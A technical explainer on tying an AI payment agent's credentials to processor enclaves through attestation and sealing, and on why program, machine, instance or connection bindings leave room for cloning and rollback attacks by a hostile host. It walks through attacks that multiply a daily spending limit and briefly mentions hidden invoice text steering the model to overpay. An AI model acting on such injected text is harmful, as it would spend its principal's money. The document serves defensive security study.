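# Binding an AI agent's credentials to an enclave, and what attestation can say about copies

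## Enclaves, measurements and attestation reports

Binding an AI agent's credentials to an enclave means keeping the keys and passwords the agent uses inside a protected region of a processor, so that only approved software can use them. The agent is a program that calls a language model in a loop. It sends the model the task and a record of what has happened so far, and the model returns a next step, such as a web search or a payment. The program carries out the step, adds the result to the record and calls the model again. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026) adds persistent memory and contact with other agents to the definition, and requires little or no human intervention between steps.

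The agent needs credentials to act on outside services. A credential is data, such as a password, that a service accepts as proof that the sender may act. An access token is a string that a service issues after a login and then accepts in place of the password, usually for a limited time. A signing key is the private half of a key pair. Its holder can sign any message, and anyone with only the public half can check the signature but cannot produce one. All three are short strings of bits, and a copy works as well as the original. On an ordinary rented server, the people who run the machine can read the agent's memory and copy its credentials.

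### Memory that the host cannot read

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a processor feature that runs a program in memory that the machine's operating system and operator cannot read or alter. The program inside is called an enclave. The host is everything outside the enclave that starts it, stops it and feeds it data. It consists of the operating system, the operator and the hypervisor, which is the software that divides one machine among several virtual machines.

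Intel's older design, SGX, protects part of a single application. The developer puts the sensitive code in the enclave and leaves the rest outside. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine, including its operating system, called a confidential VM. Existing software runs in a confidential VM nearly unchanged, which suits an agent with its many libraries, but a flaw anywhere in that larger body of software can expose the secrets. "Enclave" refers to both designs here except where the difference matters. Forough and colleagues cite a 2025 industry survey of more than 600 IT leaders in which 18% of organisations had the technology in production and 57% were piloting or testing it.

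AMD (2020) explains the mechanism in the white paper that introduced SEV-SNP. The chip encrypts each virtual machine's memory under a separate key, which it draws from a hardware random number generator and keeps in registers that software cannot read directly. A hypervisor that reads the memory sees only encrypted bytes. Encryption alone would still let the hypervisor overwrite the memory with junk, or with encrypted bytes it had saved earlier, so SEV-SNP adds a table that records the owner of each 4-kilobyte page of memory, and the processor refuses writes from anyone else. This is meant to guarantee that a virtual machine reading its private memory gets either the value it last wrote or an error. TDX similarly provides encrypted memory and processor state, integrity protection and remote attestation (Ozga, Valdez and colleagues, 2023).

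The standard threat model follows from this. The chip and the software inside the enclave count as trustworthy. The hypervisor, the host's BIOS, device drivers and other virtual machines count as malicious and possibly in league with one another. The host keeps considerable power all the same. It decides when the enclave runs and whether it runs at all, and it carries every network packet and every disk read. AMD promises no minimum running time. Nor does the model cover mistakes inside the enclave: if the agent's own code prints its key to a log, the hardware has done its job. Both vendors also exclude physical tampering with the memory of a running machine, a position that Intel (2025) and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) upheld after researchers had carried out such attacks. (A guide by the think tank RAND, *Confidential Computing,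 Secure Enclaves, and Attestation*, repeats one company's claim that enclaves are "tamper-proof against physical access". The chip makers do not claim this.)

### A payment agent

Suppose a firm lets an agent pay its small invoices. The firm's bank has the public half of a signing key K and executes any payment order with a valid signature by K. The private half is inside an enclave with the agent's code. When an invoice arrives, the code passes it to the model, which proposes a payment. Ordinary program code then adds the amount to the day's total and signs the order only if the total is at most 100 dollars.

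The limit therefore does not depend on the model's judgment. If hidden text in an invoice leads the model to propose paying 5,000 dollars, the code refuses to sign. But the limit exists only in the agent's code. The bank keeps no count of its own and pays any payment request signed with K, so it wants to know that only that code can use K.

### Loading and hashing

The host that loads the program is also the suspected attacker, so something must record what it loaded. The record is a hash, a short string of fixed length computed from an input of any length. Changing a single bit of the input gives an unrelated output, and for the hash functions used here, nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same output.

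*Innovative Technology for CPU Based Attestation and Sealing* (Anati, Gueron and colleagues, 2013) describes the procedure for SGX. While the host builds the enclave, the processor logs each memory page's contents, position and security flags. The hash of that log becomes final when the enclave starts. On SEV-SNP, the hypervisor hands the initial pages to a separate security processor on the chip, which hashes their contents, addresses and types as it puts them in place. In both cases, the final hash is the enclave's measurement, which we call M for the payment agent. The host can still load a version with a limit of 10,000 dollars, but that version has a different measurement.

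M describes only the starting state. It stays the same while the agent reads invoices, updates its total and accumulates a conversation with the model. K cannot be in the measured image, because the image starts out unencrypted and the host can read it. M also covers only what the developer put in the image. In the payment agent, the limit is part of the measured code. If the developer had instead kept it in a settings file that the program reads from disk after starting, the host could edit the file without changing M. For Contrast, an Edgeless Systems product for confidential VMs, the measurement covers the operating system's kernel, the first small file system it loads and its start-up options. Software loaded later is protected only if the measured software checks it.

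### The signed report

The bank is somewhere else and cannot inspect the enclave. It needs a statement of M from something it has reason to believe, and the processor supplies one in the form of an attestation report. On SEV-SNP, software in the confidential VM asks the security processor for a report over an encrypted channel, whose keys the security processor created at launch. The hypervisor passes the messages along without being able to read them. AMD's *SEV Secure Nested Paging Firmware ABI Specification* (2025) lists the fields of the report. These matter most for the payment agent:

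| Field | Where the value comes from | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement | Chip firmware, at launch | 384-bit hash of the initial memory |
| Report data | The enclave, at each request | 512 bits of the enclave's own choosing |
| Policy | The enclave's owner, at launch | Permissions, such as whether debugging is on |
| Versions | Chip firmware | Patch level of the trusted firmware |
| Chip identifier | Chip firmware | A number unique to the processor, or zeros if masked |

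The policy field is easy to overlook, but if it permits debugging, the host can access the enclave's memory even when the measurement is correct.

The firmware signs the report with an attestation key. An AMD chip computes this key from a secret fused into its silicon and the version numbers of its trusted firmware, so each chip has its own key, and a chip running old, flawed firmware cannot compute the key for the repaired version. A cloud company can instead have its machines sign with a key derived from a seed that AMD keeps for that company. In SGX, the processor first produces a report that only another enclave on the same machine can check. A special enclave called the quoting enclave then checks the report and replaces its internal check value with a signature that outsiders can verify.

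The bank can't rely on a signature unless it knows whose key made it. It learns this from a certificate, which is a signed statement that a given public key belongs to a given holder. Certificates form a chain, in which AMD's root key signs a certificate for an intermediate AMD authority, the authority signs one for the chip's attestation key, and the attestation key signs the report. The bank needs only AMD's root certificate in advance to check reports from machines it has not dealt with before.

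If the whole chain is valid, the bank knows that a genuine AMD chip produced the report, and that the report data came from the enclave whose measurement the report contains. An enclave can therefore tie a public key to its own measurement by putting the key's hash in the report data.

### The challenge and the decision

An old report's signature stays valid, so the host could record a report and replay it months later. The usual remedy is a nonce, a random number that the checking party generates for each check. The payment agent registers its key with the bank as follows.

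1. The bank sends a nonce.
2. The agent's code, inside the enclave, generates the key pair K. It hashes the nonce together with the public half and requests a report with that hash as report data.
3. The chip's firmware signs the report. The host carries the report and the public half to the bank.
4. The bank follows the certificates up to AMD's root, then checks the firmware versions, the debugging setting and the measurement.
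5. The bank recomputes the hash from its own nonce and the public key it received. If the hash matches the report data, it registers the key.

The host handles every message in this exchange but gains little from doing so. If it substitutes its own public key, that key won't match the hash in the report. It cannot sign a new report itself, and if it runs a different program to obtain one, the report will contain the wrong measurement. Contrast uses this method, filling the report data with a hash of the challenger's nonce and the public key that the virtual machine uses for encrypted connections.

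A credential that somebody else issues, such as a password, must be sent into the enclave. Anati and colleagues describe an enclave that generates a temporary key pair and gets the public key attested. The service then encrypts the credential with that public key, and only the enclave can decrypt it.

A matching nonce shows only that the report was signed after the nonce existed, and the values in the report may be much older. Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues point this out in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, a general vocabulary for attestation published by the internet standards body IETF. They also note that many TEEs have no trustworthy clock of their own. A host that controlled the date could get around a daily limit by telling the agent every few minutes that a new day had begun, releasing another 100 dollars each time. The payment agent therefore takes the date from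 fresh, signed messages from the bank.

The relying party, here the bank, decides whether to accept the credential. Birkholz and colleagues distinguish it from the verifier, which examines the evidence and passes on a verdict, but here the bank does both jobs. By default, a relying party trusts nobody and grants access only when the evidence satisfies its policy. Birkholz and colleagues warn against relying on the maker's certificate alone when only some devices should have access. For example, a company that checks the health of laptops joining its network does not want to admit every healthy laptop of the same brand.

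A genuine AMD chip can run any program, so the bank compares the measurement with a list of approved values. To rely on that list, the bank must know what the approved programs do, and it can't tell from a hash alone whether a program enforces a spending limit. Somebody has to read the source code, build it and confirm that the result hashes to M. But anyone with a suitable server can start the same program and obtain a report with the same M and a key of their own. The attestation shows which program holds the key, but not which customer the program works for, so the firm must also confirm to the bank that this public key belongs to its account.

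### Sealing

An enclave's memory disappears when the enclave stops. If K existed only there, every restart would mean registering a new key. Sealing avoids this. The enclave encrypts K under a sealing key and gives the encrypted result to the host to store on disk. It does not store the sealing key anywhere, because the processor can compute it again on request. In simplified form:

sealing key = F(chip secret, measurement, version numbers)

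F is a one-way function, so nobody can compute the chip secret from the sealing key. Intel (2016) describes the chip secret for SGX as a value burned into the processor's fuses during manufacture and unknown to Intel. After a restart, the same program on the same chip has the same inputs, so it gets the same sealing key and can decrypt K. A different program on that chip, or the same program on another chip, gets a different key and cannot decrypt K, because the measurement or the chip secret differs. SGX also includes in the key's inputs a value that the machine's owner can change, for instance before selling the machine. Changing it makes all previously sealed data unreadable.

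The formula holds only if the programmer chooses to include the measurement in the key derivation. SGX can instead use the identity of the developer who signed the enclave. Version 2 can then open what version 1 sealed, which makes updates easy, but the developer may have changed the spending limit in version 2. The simplified sealing function in Intel's development kit seals to the developer's identity by default. On SEV-SNP, too, including the measurement in the derived key is optional. If a payment agent leaves it out, another program on the same machine could open the agent's sealed key, provided the host launched that program with the same values in the fields that always enter the derivation. The payment agent in this report includes its measurement on both platforms.

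With that choice made, the bank has good reason to conclude that only the program with the 100-dollar limit can sign with K. The enclave generated K and never sends it out in the clear, the only copy on disk opens only for code with measurement M on the same chip, and the bank has checked that M is that program. But the bank did not check how many copies of the program were running, so it can't conclude that only one agent can use K or that the firm can lose at most 100 dollars a day.

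## Tying a credential to a program, a machine, an instance or a connection

A relying party can tell two enclaves apart only by a value that differs in their evidence. If it accepts a credential from one enclave because of a value in that enclave's evidence, it will also accept the credential from any other enclave with the same value. If that value is the measurement, the relying party will accept the credential from every copy of the payment agent, since every copy has the measurement M.

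An instance is one running copy of a program, from start to end. A clone is a second instance with the same measurement that can act under the same credential or from the same saved state. What a credential is tied to determines which clones can use it.

| Tied to | Value that the check uses | Copies it excludes | Copies it admits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program | Measurement, or the developer's signing identity | Altered or unrelated programs | Every instance of the program, on any machine |
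| Machine | Chip identifier, or a key derived from the chip's secret | Instances on other machines | Every instance on that machine |
| Instance | Random number drawn at launch, or a public key whose private half stays in memory | Every other launch, even on the same machine | For a key, any copy of the memory that contains it |
| Connection | Value derived from one encrypted session | Evidence from another session | Every instance that opens a session of its own |

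A relying party can require both M and a particular chip. This excludes other programs on that chip and the same program on other chips, but two enclaves with the same M on the same chip would both pass.

### The program

Intel calls the measurement of an SGX enclave MRENCLAVE and the identity of the developer who signed it MRSIGNER. Any instance of one exact build can access a credential tied to MRENCLAVE. If the credential is tied to MRSIGNER instead, every version of the payment agent can access it, as can anything else the same developer has signed.

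For TDX, Intel (2025) defines a measurement called MRTD, a 384-bit hash of the process by which the host built the virtual machine. Four further registers, the RTMRs, record what the virtual machine loads after it has started. They begin at zero, and the software inside can change them in only one way:

new value = SHA-384(old value, x)

SHA-384 is a standard hash function, and x is usually the hash of the next piece of software. Nobody can remove an entry, so a relying party that knows the expected final value can check the whole sequence. If the payment agent kept its spending limit in a settings file, the measured code could hash the file into a register before reading it, and editing the limit would change the register's final value. The registers do not distinguish between clones, because two instances that load the same files end up with the same values.

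Nitro Enclaves is the design used by AWS, Amazon's cloud business. A customer rents a virtual machine, called the parent, and splits off some of its processors and memory as an enclave. AWS's hypervisor signs the attestation, so the customer has to trust AWS. AWS's *Cryptographic attestation* lists six measurements, held in numbered registers called PCRs. PCR0 is the hash of the enclave's image file, and PCR1 and PCR2 cover the kernel and the application separately. PCR8 covers the certificate with which the developer signed the image, so it roughly corresponds to MRSIGNER. PCR3 and PCR4 describe the parent.

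### The machine

*TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) lists where each platform's attestation evidence contains the chip identifier. On SGX and TDX, the identifier is the PPID, which is in the certificate Intel issues for the machine. On SEV-SNP, it is the CHIP_ID field of the attestation report. On CCA, Arm's design for confidential VMs, it is a platform instance ID in the part of the evidence that describes the hardware. Sakurai tested CCA on an emulator because no production hardware was available.

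An attestation key is a poor identifier for a machine because it changes with every update of the trusted firmware. The PPID does not depend on firmware versions, according to Intel's *SGX PCK Certificate CRL Spec 1.4*, so organisations can use it to keep registers of the chips they own.

These identifiers don't always identify a single chip. Intel defines the PPID as unique to "the processor package or platform instance", and its registration service returns one PPID for a server with several processor packages. On SEV-SNP, the host can mask the CHIP_ID field in every report. If the chip's own key signed the report, the relying party can still recognise the chip, because AMD's certificate for that key contains the hardware identifier (Glaze, 2025, *CoRIM profile for AMD SEV-SNP ATTESTATION_REPORT*). But if the machine signs with the key that AMD maintains for a cloud company, the certificate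 identifies only the company. If CHIP_ID is also masked, the bank can tell that one of that company's machines ran the program, but not which one.

On Nitro, PCR4 is a hash of the ID of the parent, which is a rented virtual machine. A policy that requires specific values of both PCR0 and PCR4 can admit several enclaves at a time. Until January 2023, it could admit only one, because each parent could run only one enclave and a second parent would have a different PCR4. AWS (2023) then began to allow several enclaves per parent. According to AWS's *Working with multiple enclaves* (2025), a parent can run up to four enclaves, all of which can use the same image file. In its illustration, two of the three enclaves on one parent use the same file.

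Those two enclaves have the same PCR0, PCR1, PCR2 and PCR8 because they run the same image, and the same PCR3 and PCR4 because they have the same parent. The measurements therefore don't distinguish them, although AWS calls the measurements "unique to an enclave". Each enclave has its own ID, but that ID is not one of the six measurements, so a policy on the parent's ID still admits up to four running copies of the same program.

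PCR3 is a hash of the name of the parent's IAM role, a set of permissions that a customer assigns to its machines. That name contains the customer's account number, so PCR3 can help identify whose payment agent this is, which a measurement does not show. But a customer can assign one role to any number of machines. AWS recommends using PCR3 and PCR8 together for flexibility. This combination admits every image signed with the developer's certificate on every machine with the role, which is convenient for updates and failovers but does not limit the number of copies.

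### The instance

When a host launches a virtual machine on SEV-SNP, the firmware draws a random 256-bit value, the REPORT_ID, and includes it in every attestation report for as long as that virtual machine runs. Two launches of the payment agent on the same chip have the same measurement but different REPORT_IDs. The chance that any two of a billion launches share a REPORT_ID is less than 1 in 10^59.

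The firmware also generates a new REPORT_ID when it imports a virtual machine from another server, although the program inside continues where it left off. Some AMD firmware once failed to generate the new ID. According to Vulners' *CVE-2021-26349*, the flaw could lead a virtual machine to trust a dishonest migration agent, the program that supervises such moves.

TDX reports lack an equivalent. Intel's TDX software creates a random 256-bit identifier for each virtual machine and uses it to track links between virtual machines on the same server. But Intel does not list the identifier among the report's fields, so a remote bank doesn't see it.

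An enclave can supply the missing value itself. When it starts, it generates a key pair, called an instance key, and keeps it only in memory. It then ties the public half to its report, as the payment agent does with K.

An instance key is also more practical than a REPORT_ID. Anyone who has seen a report can repeat its REPORT_ID, so the number is proof only as part of a signed report. With an instance key, the agent needs only one report, at registration, and can then sign every payment order itself. But the key moves with the memory, so a virtual machine that moves to another server keeps its old instance key and gets a new REPORT_ID. A bank that checks only signatures won't notice the move.

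In a draft standard for describing SEV-SNP evidence, Glaze notes that a case could be made for using the REPORT_ID, the CHIP_ID or the cloud company's identifier as the instance identifier. Glaze chooses the chip or the company, and files the REPORT_ID under measurements because it is shorter-lived. Under this convention, when a policy requires a "known instance", that instance can be a server with many copies of the payment agent on it, or a whole cloud company.

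### The connection

Most encrypted connections on the internet use a protocol called TLS. When a connection opens, the two ends exchange random values and use them to compute shared keys, so each session has different keys. Both ends can also derive another value from this exchange that nobody else can compute. The enclave hashes this value into the report data to tie its evidence to the connection. The bank derives the value itself and checks it against the report. A report from any other session fails this check, even if the same enclave requested it a second earlier.

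This works only if the connection ends inside the enclave. If the host handles the encryption and passes the contents to the enclave, it has the session keys and can add its own payment orders. Protocols that combine attestation with TLS are called attested TLS, and some have known weaknesses.

A clone can pass this check by opening its own session, deriving the value for that session and getting its own report. Connection binding lets the bank determine who is at the other end of this connection, but not how many other connections exist.

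### Who has seen the secret

Binding a secret to an enclave does little good if someone copied the secret beforehand. The three usual ways to provide an enclave with a secret differ in how much opportunity they leave for such copying.

With sealing, any instance that can derive the sealing key can open the secret. Intel says that data sealed to MRENCLAVE is available to "identical enclave instantiations", so the host can copy the encrypted file and give it to every such instance it starts on that machine. TDX works similarly. A request specifies which registers, settings and version numbers to take into account, and Intel states that any virtual machine on the same platform with compatible values can decrypt.

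SEV-SNP needs more care, because the enclave chooses among three root keys from which the firmware can derive the sealing key:

- The chip's own key gives a sealing key that no other chip can derive.
- The cloud company's key does not depend on the chip. AMD computes it from the company's seed and the firmware version, and uses a chip secret only to encrypt it for delivery. It follows that the same program, launched with the same settings, could derive the same sealing key on any of the company's machines with that firmware.
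- The virtual machine's root key is random at each launch, unless a migration agent supplies it. Without such an agent, a restarted program cannot open what it sealed before.

If the cloud company's key is loaded, the firmware uses it by default, and the host can block a virtual machine from using the chip's own key. The payment agent therefore has to request the chip's key explicitly and stop if the firmware rejects the request. Otherwise, other machines may be able to unseal its copy of K.

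The hardware also doesn't distinguish between programs inside one confidential VM. *The Definitive SEV Guest API Documentation*, part of the Linux kernel's documentation, describes a device file through which software in the VM requests derived keys. Any process with permission to open this file can make the same request as the payment agent and receive the same key.

Sealing has no effect on copies that already exist. If an administrator created K on a laptop and uploaded it, the administrator may still have a copy after the enclave seals K.

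A key service releases a secret to any enclave whose attestation report meets a policy. AWS's Key Management Service (KMS) does this for Nitro Enclaves:

1. The customer encrypts the credential under a key in KMS and attaches a policy to that key. AWS's *Condition keys for Nitro Enclaves* gives an example that requires a particular role and a particular PCR0.
2. The enclave generates a temporary key pair. It asks AWS's hypervisor for a signed attestation document that contains the measurements and the temporary public key.
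3. The enclave sends this document and the encrypted credential to KMS by way of the parent.
4. KMS checks the signature and compares the measurements with the policy. If they match, it decrypts the credential and encrypts it again with the temporary public key.
5. The enclave decrypts the credential with its temporary private key.

The parent sees only encrypted data, but KMS handles the credential unencrypted, and so did whoever issued it. Anyone allowed to edit the policy can get the credential by adding another program's measurement. KMS also gives the same credential to every enclave that meets the policy. Most customers want this from a key service, because when a server fails, a replacement elsewhere can fetch the credential and carry on. Sealing the credential to a chip would prevent that. Even a policy that names all six measurements can't distinguish two enclaves that run the same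 image on the same parent.

In the remaining method, which the payment agent uses, the enclave generates K, so nobody outside has ever had the private half. This method depends on good random numbers, because a host that could predict or repeat them could work out K, or get two instances to generate the same K. The host also cannot attach a key of its own to the report. Recent AMD firmware will issue a report about a virtual machine at the host's request, but AMD specifies that the firmware then fills the report data with zeros.

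At first, K is tied to a single instance. Once the payment agent seals K to a file, the hardware restricts access to it only by program and chip. A second instance with measurement M on that chip can then open the file, just as a restarted one can.

### Tokens tied to a key

Many services give an agent an access token, usually under OAuth, a common standard for delegating access, instead of accepting signatures from the agent's own key. An ordinary OAuth token is a bearer token, so the service accepts it from anyone who sends it. A thief who finds the agent's token in a log file can use it from any computer, and the enclave can't prevent this. Two extensions of OAuth tie the token to a key that the sender must prove it holds.

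The older extension uses mutual TLS. Ordinary TLS requires only the server to prove its identity with a certificate, but in mutual TLS the client also presents a certificate and signs part of the opening exchange with the matching private key. The token contains a hash of the client's certificate, and the service refuses the token if the hash doesn't match the certificate on the connection.

The newer extension, DPoP (Demonstrating Proof of Possession), applies to single requests, so it also works when a proxy sits between the agent and the service:

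1. The agent asks for a token and signs the request with its private key. The token's issuer puts a hash of the public key in the token.
2. With every later request, the agent sends the token and a fresh signed statement. The statement contains the type and address of the request, the time, a unique number and a hash of the token.
3. The service checks that the key in the token made the signature and that the statement fits the request. It can also refuse a unique number that it has seen before.

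Someone who copies the token but not the private key can't produce the next signed statement. Neither extension specifies where the private key must be kept, so it can be in a file on an ordinary server. To tie a token to an enclave, the issuer must check an attestation report for the public key before issuing the token. Two clones that hold the same private key can both use the token, even with mutual TLS, because a client can open any number of connections with the same certificate.

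### Names that replicas share

Companies that run many services often identify each one by a name. SPIFFE is a set of open standards for such names, for example spiffe://acme.com/billing/payments. The name belongs to a workload, which SPIFFE defines as a single piece of software deployed with a particular configuration for a single purpose. A workload may consist of many running instances and span many machines. SPIFFE gives the example of a web server that runs on more or fewer machines as demand changes. Replicas of a service therefore normally share one SPIFFE ID, so other services can connect to "payments" regardless of which replica answers.

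A workload proves its name with a document signed by an authority in its organisation, either a token or a certificate with a private key. SPIFFE recommends certificates wherever possible, because an attacker who intercepts a token can replay it. The private keys are short-lived and replaced automatically, which limits how long a thief can use a stolen one. Replicas can each keep getting new keys under the shared name, so the short lifetimes do not limit them.

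With SPIFFE, an agent in an enclave receives its private key from a local service, so the key has existed outside the agent's own process. If that service runs on the host, the host can read the key. SPIFFE assumes that workloads are well isolated from one another but does not specify how to isolate them.

An organisation can choose narrower names. *Best practices*, from the access-control software company Teleport, includes a SPIFFE ID that ends with the name of one virtual machine on one server in London. The format doesn't stop the authority from issuing the same name to two machines, so the authority has to keep it unique. Even then, two copies of the agent could run on the same machine.

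### The payment agent under each binding

Suppose the host wants to get past the 100-dollar daily limit and has plenty of servers. It can't change the agent's code, but it can start the agent as often as it likes. Each instance keeps its own daily total and signs orders for up to 100 dollars, so n instances with the same key can spend 100n dollars a day.

If the firm ties K only to the program, for example through a key service that releases K to any enclave with the right measurement, the host can start ten enclaves on ten servers. All ten have the right measurement, so all ten receive K. The bank sees valid signatures from a registered key and pays out 1,000 dollars. Using DPoP tokens instead of signed orders would not prevent this, because all ten instances hold the private key.

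Tying K to the machine as well excludes the other nine servers, but the host can still start several instances on the remaining one. On Nitro, with a policy on PCR0 and PCR4, four enclaves can run at once and spend 400 dollars between them. If the host then stops one and starts another, the new enclave's total begins at zero, so it can spend more on top of the 400 dollars.

With connection binding, the bank demands a new report tied to each session. The ten clones open ten sessions and spend 1,000 dollars. If the bank allows only one session at a time, the clones can take turns, each spending its 100 dollars and then closing the connection.

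Instance binding limits the loss better. The agent keeps K in memory without sealing it, and the bank registers only the matching public key. A clone generates a different key, which the bank refuses, so the loss stays at 100 dollars a day while the first instance runs. But if the agent crashes, K is lost, and the firm has to register the key of a new instance, whose spending total starts at zero. The host can cause a crash at any time, so if the bank accepts a replacement key every hour without further checks, the host can spend 2,400 dollars a day while running only one instance at a time.

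## Why a measurement does not single out one copy on a machine

The argument that sealing leaves K with a single agent has four steps:

1. The payment agent sealed K to the measurement M on one machine.
2. Only an enclave with measurement M on that machine can derive the key that opens the sealed file.
3. Every enclave that gets K from the file therefore runs the program with the 100-dollar limit.
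4. Therefore one agent holds K.

Steps 1 to 3 hold as long as the hardware works and the agent's code doesn't leak K. Step 4 doesn't follow from them, because every holder of K could have measurement M whether there is one holder or fifty. To reach step 4, the bank would also have to know that at most one enclave with measurement M can run on the machine, and SGX has no such rule. Briongos, Karame and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Real Menace of Cloning Attacks on SGX Applications* that only the machine's resources limit how many enclaves the host can run at once, whatever program it loads into them.

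The host can get a second holder of K without breaking anything, by loading the program again and giving the new enclave a copy of the sealed file. The inputs to the sealing key are the same for both enclaves, so the new one gets the same key and opens the file. According to Briongos and colleagues, Intel acknowledges that SGX has no mechanism to tell apart two enclaves loaded with the same binary on one platform.

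A single platform can also be a large server with several processors. The operating system may move a running program from one processor to another, so the program's sealed data has to stay readable on all of them. *Supporting Intel® SGX on Multi-Package Platforms* (Johnson, Makaram et al., 2021) describes Intel's solution. When the server is first set up, its processors agree on a common set of random keys, and each processor stores a copy encrypted under its own hardware key. A clone on one processor can therefore open what the original sealed on another processor in the same server.

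### Copying memory and copying files

Briongos and Soriente (2023), in *No Forking Way*, distinguish live cloning, which copies a running program together with its memory, from non-live cloning, which copies only the code and whatever the program has saved to disk.

SGX blocks live cloning. The processor records which enclave owns each page of protected memory, and the host can't reassign an encrypted page from one enclave to another. An instance key that exists only in memory therefore stays with its instance. Sealing also blocks non-live cloning onto a different machine, because that machine derives a different sealing key. But SGX does not block non-live cloning on the same machine, which is enough to obtain K.

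A non-live clone lacks whatever the original had only in memory, such as its conversation with the model. This hardly hinders an attacker who wants to get past a spending limit. If the agent keeps its daily spending total only in memory, the clone's total starts at zero.

### Cloning and rollback

Suppose the firm changes the agent to seal its daily total along with K after every payment, so that a restart no longer resets the total. The host wants the agent to pay two invoices, one for 70 dollars and one for 60 dollars.

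- Without interference, the agent pays the first invoice and saves a total of 70. It refuses the second, which would bring the total to 130.
- In a rollback, the host lets the agent pay the 70 dollars, stops it, and restarts it with the file from before the payment. The agent reads a total of zero and pays the 60 dollars as well.
- In a cloning attack, the host starts two instances from the file with the total of zero. It gives one invoice to each, and both pay.

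Both attacks fork the agent's history and cost the firm 130 dollars, but they need different defences. Rollback depends on an outdated file. The usual remedy is a monotonic counter, a number that the hardware can only increase, which lets an enclave recognise an old file. Cloning works without an old file, because zero is the correct and latest total when the two instances start, and both pass the check.

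A counter does narrow the opportunity because, as Briongos and Soriente note, the clones must then run at the same time, between two updates of the saved state. If the host starts the second instance after the first has saved its total of 70 dollars, the second loads that total and refuses the other invoice.

The distinction between cloning and rollback also applies outside SGX. *On Securing the Software Development Lifecycle in IoT RISC-V Trusted Execution Environments* (2026) describes the same cloning attack on enclaves for small RISC-V devices, and treats rollback as a separate problem that remains even where nobody can clone the enclave. *Reinforcing Secure Live Migration through Verifiable State Management* (2025), which is about moving running enclaves between machines, also lists the two attacks separately.

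### Surviving a restart

If Intel had designed the processor to give every instance a different sealing key, a restarted agent couldn't open its own file, which would defeat the purpose of sealing. The processor can't distinguish a restarted agent from a clone, because both have measurement M, run on the same machine and receive the same file. They differ only in whether the earlier instance is still running, which is not an input to the key derivation.

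If the agent saves K so that it survives a restart, any clone on the machine can open it. Keeping K only in memory prevents this, but K is then lost when the instance stops.

*The Forking Way* (Wilde, Gruel and colleagues, 2024) describes a payment network, Twilight, that accepts the second outcome. Relays in the network pass payments along, and each relay's enclave generates a key pair when it starts. A contract on a blockchain ties the payment channel between two relays to their enclaves' public keys. If a dishonest relay receives an encrypted payment and hands it to two clones in order to claim it twice, only the clone with the matching private key can decrypt it, so the relay gains nothing. The drawback is that Twilight's enclaves save no state and can't tolerate a crash.

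Wilde and colleagues examined 29 blockchain platforms that use enclaves. Seven of them identify an enclave by a key it generates at startup and never saves. On three of the seven, somebody has to keep a list of current keys and replace a crashed enclave's key with its successor's. The other four don't need one because clones do no harm there.

### Which designs can be cloned

Briongos and colleagues examined 72 published designs that use SGX and found 14 that a host can attack by cloning. The designs come from two public lists of SGX papers and projects. The team excluded software libraries and frameworks, since cloning requires a concrete enclave. They also excluded projects without proper design documents, which made up 55 of the 148 in the relevant categories. For each remaining design, they asked whether it seals its state and whether the host could exploit a rollback or a clone to do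 something meaningful beyond disrupting the service.

Eleven of the 14 vulnerable designs have no protection against forking. The other three use monotonic counters to stop rollback, but can still be cloned. Seven of the 14 never seal state, so they have nothing to roll back, but they can also be cloned.

The attacks fall into three classes:

| What the enclave does | Vulnerable designs | Example | What the host gains by cloning |
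|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps a database whose bookkeeping is only in memory | 5 | Aria | It can show two clients different versions of the same database |
| Saves its state to disk | 7 | BI-SGX | It can choose between several valid saved states |
| Hides who sent a request | 2 | PrivaTube | It can link requests to the people who sent them |

Aria stores records for several clients and gives each record a counter, so the host can't replace it with an older version. Suppose the host starts two Aria enclaves and connects one client to each. Both clients check the attestation and find nothing wrong. If one client then changes a customer's record, the other doesn't see the change, because its enclave has a separate set of counters.

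PrivaTube passes viewers' requests for video segments through an enclave, so the server can't tell who asked for which segment. This works only if many viewers share the enclave, but a dishonest server can start a separate clone of the enclave for each viewer and watch which clone forwards which request.

BI-SGX shows how a clone can get past a counter. It runs researchers' computations on private data that other people have uploaded. The enclave seals each data item, and a database outside the enclave stores it under an index number. In the original version, nothing in the sealed item recorded its number, so the host could answer a request for item 9 with any other item. An earlier team proposed taking the number from a monotonic counter and sealing it together with the data. Briongos and Soriente implemented this repair and then broke it with two clones:

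1. The counter stands at 7. The host gives each clone a different data item.
2. The first clone raises the counter to 8, and the host pauses it before it can read the result.
3. The second clone raises the counter to 9.
4. The host lets both continue. Both read 9, and each seals its own item under that number.

The host can now return either item when a researcher asks for number 9. Two instances used the counter at once, although it never went backwards. The payment agent belongs in the same class as BI-SGX because it saves K and its total to disk. SGX-KMS, which manages cryptographic keys, is also in this class. It was the only one of the five key and password managers in the study that the team found vulnerable to cloning.

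About a fifth of the designs (14 of 72) are vulnerable to cloning, but this does not estimate the fraction of enclaves in commercial use that are vulnerable. The lists contain many research prototypes, and more than half of the 72 designs have no complete open-source implementation. The fraction also depends heavily on the type of application. Nine of the 14 databases in the study are vulnerable, but none of the seven machine learning systems are. For 46 of the 58 designs that are not vulnerable, the team marked cloning as not applicable. Eleven others rely on a trusted third party, such as a blockchain, to keep a single history. The last one, Proof of Luck, reserves every monotonic counter on the machine when it starts, which leaves none for a clone or any other program.

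The count of 14 may be too low, because the study lists the blockchain platform Phala as protected, although Wilde and colleagues had already cloned a Phala enclave on a local test network. They gave a second enclave the first one's sealed data, then cut the second enclave off from the blockchain. After a user changed a stored value from false to true, the clone still returned "false", and nothing in its replies distinguished them from the first enclave's.

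### What more copies are worth

When every clone of the payment agent starts from a total of zero, n clones can spend 100n dollars a day. If a counter prevents rollback, the host has to start from the latest total, but this helps the firm only when the agent has already spent most of its allowance. Suppose the file contains a total of s dollars, and the host gets n instances, including the original, to that state before any of them saves a new total. Each can spend another 100 − s dollars, so the day's spending is

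s + n(100 − s)

With s = 40 and n = 10, this comes to 640 dollars.

Cloning also helps an attacker when an enclave's result depends on chance. Wilde and colleagues give the example of proof of useful work, a method for choosing who may add the next block to a blockchain. A participant, called a miner, runs a client's computing job in an enclave. When the job is done, the enclave draws a random number, and the miner may propose a block if the number is above a threshold. The attestation shows that the enclave drew the number correctly. The signed result also contains the hash of the current block, so rolling the enclave back to an earlier block produces a result that nobody accepts.

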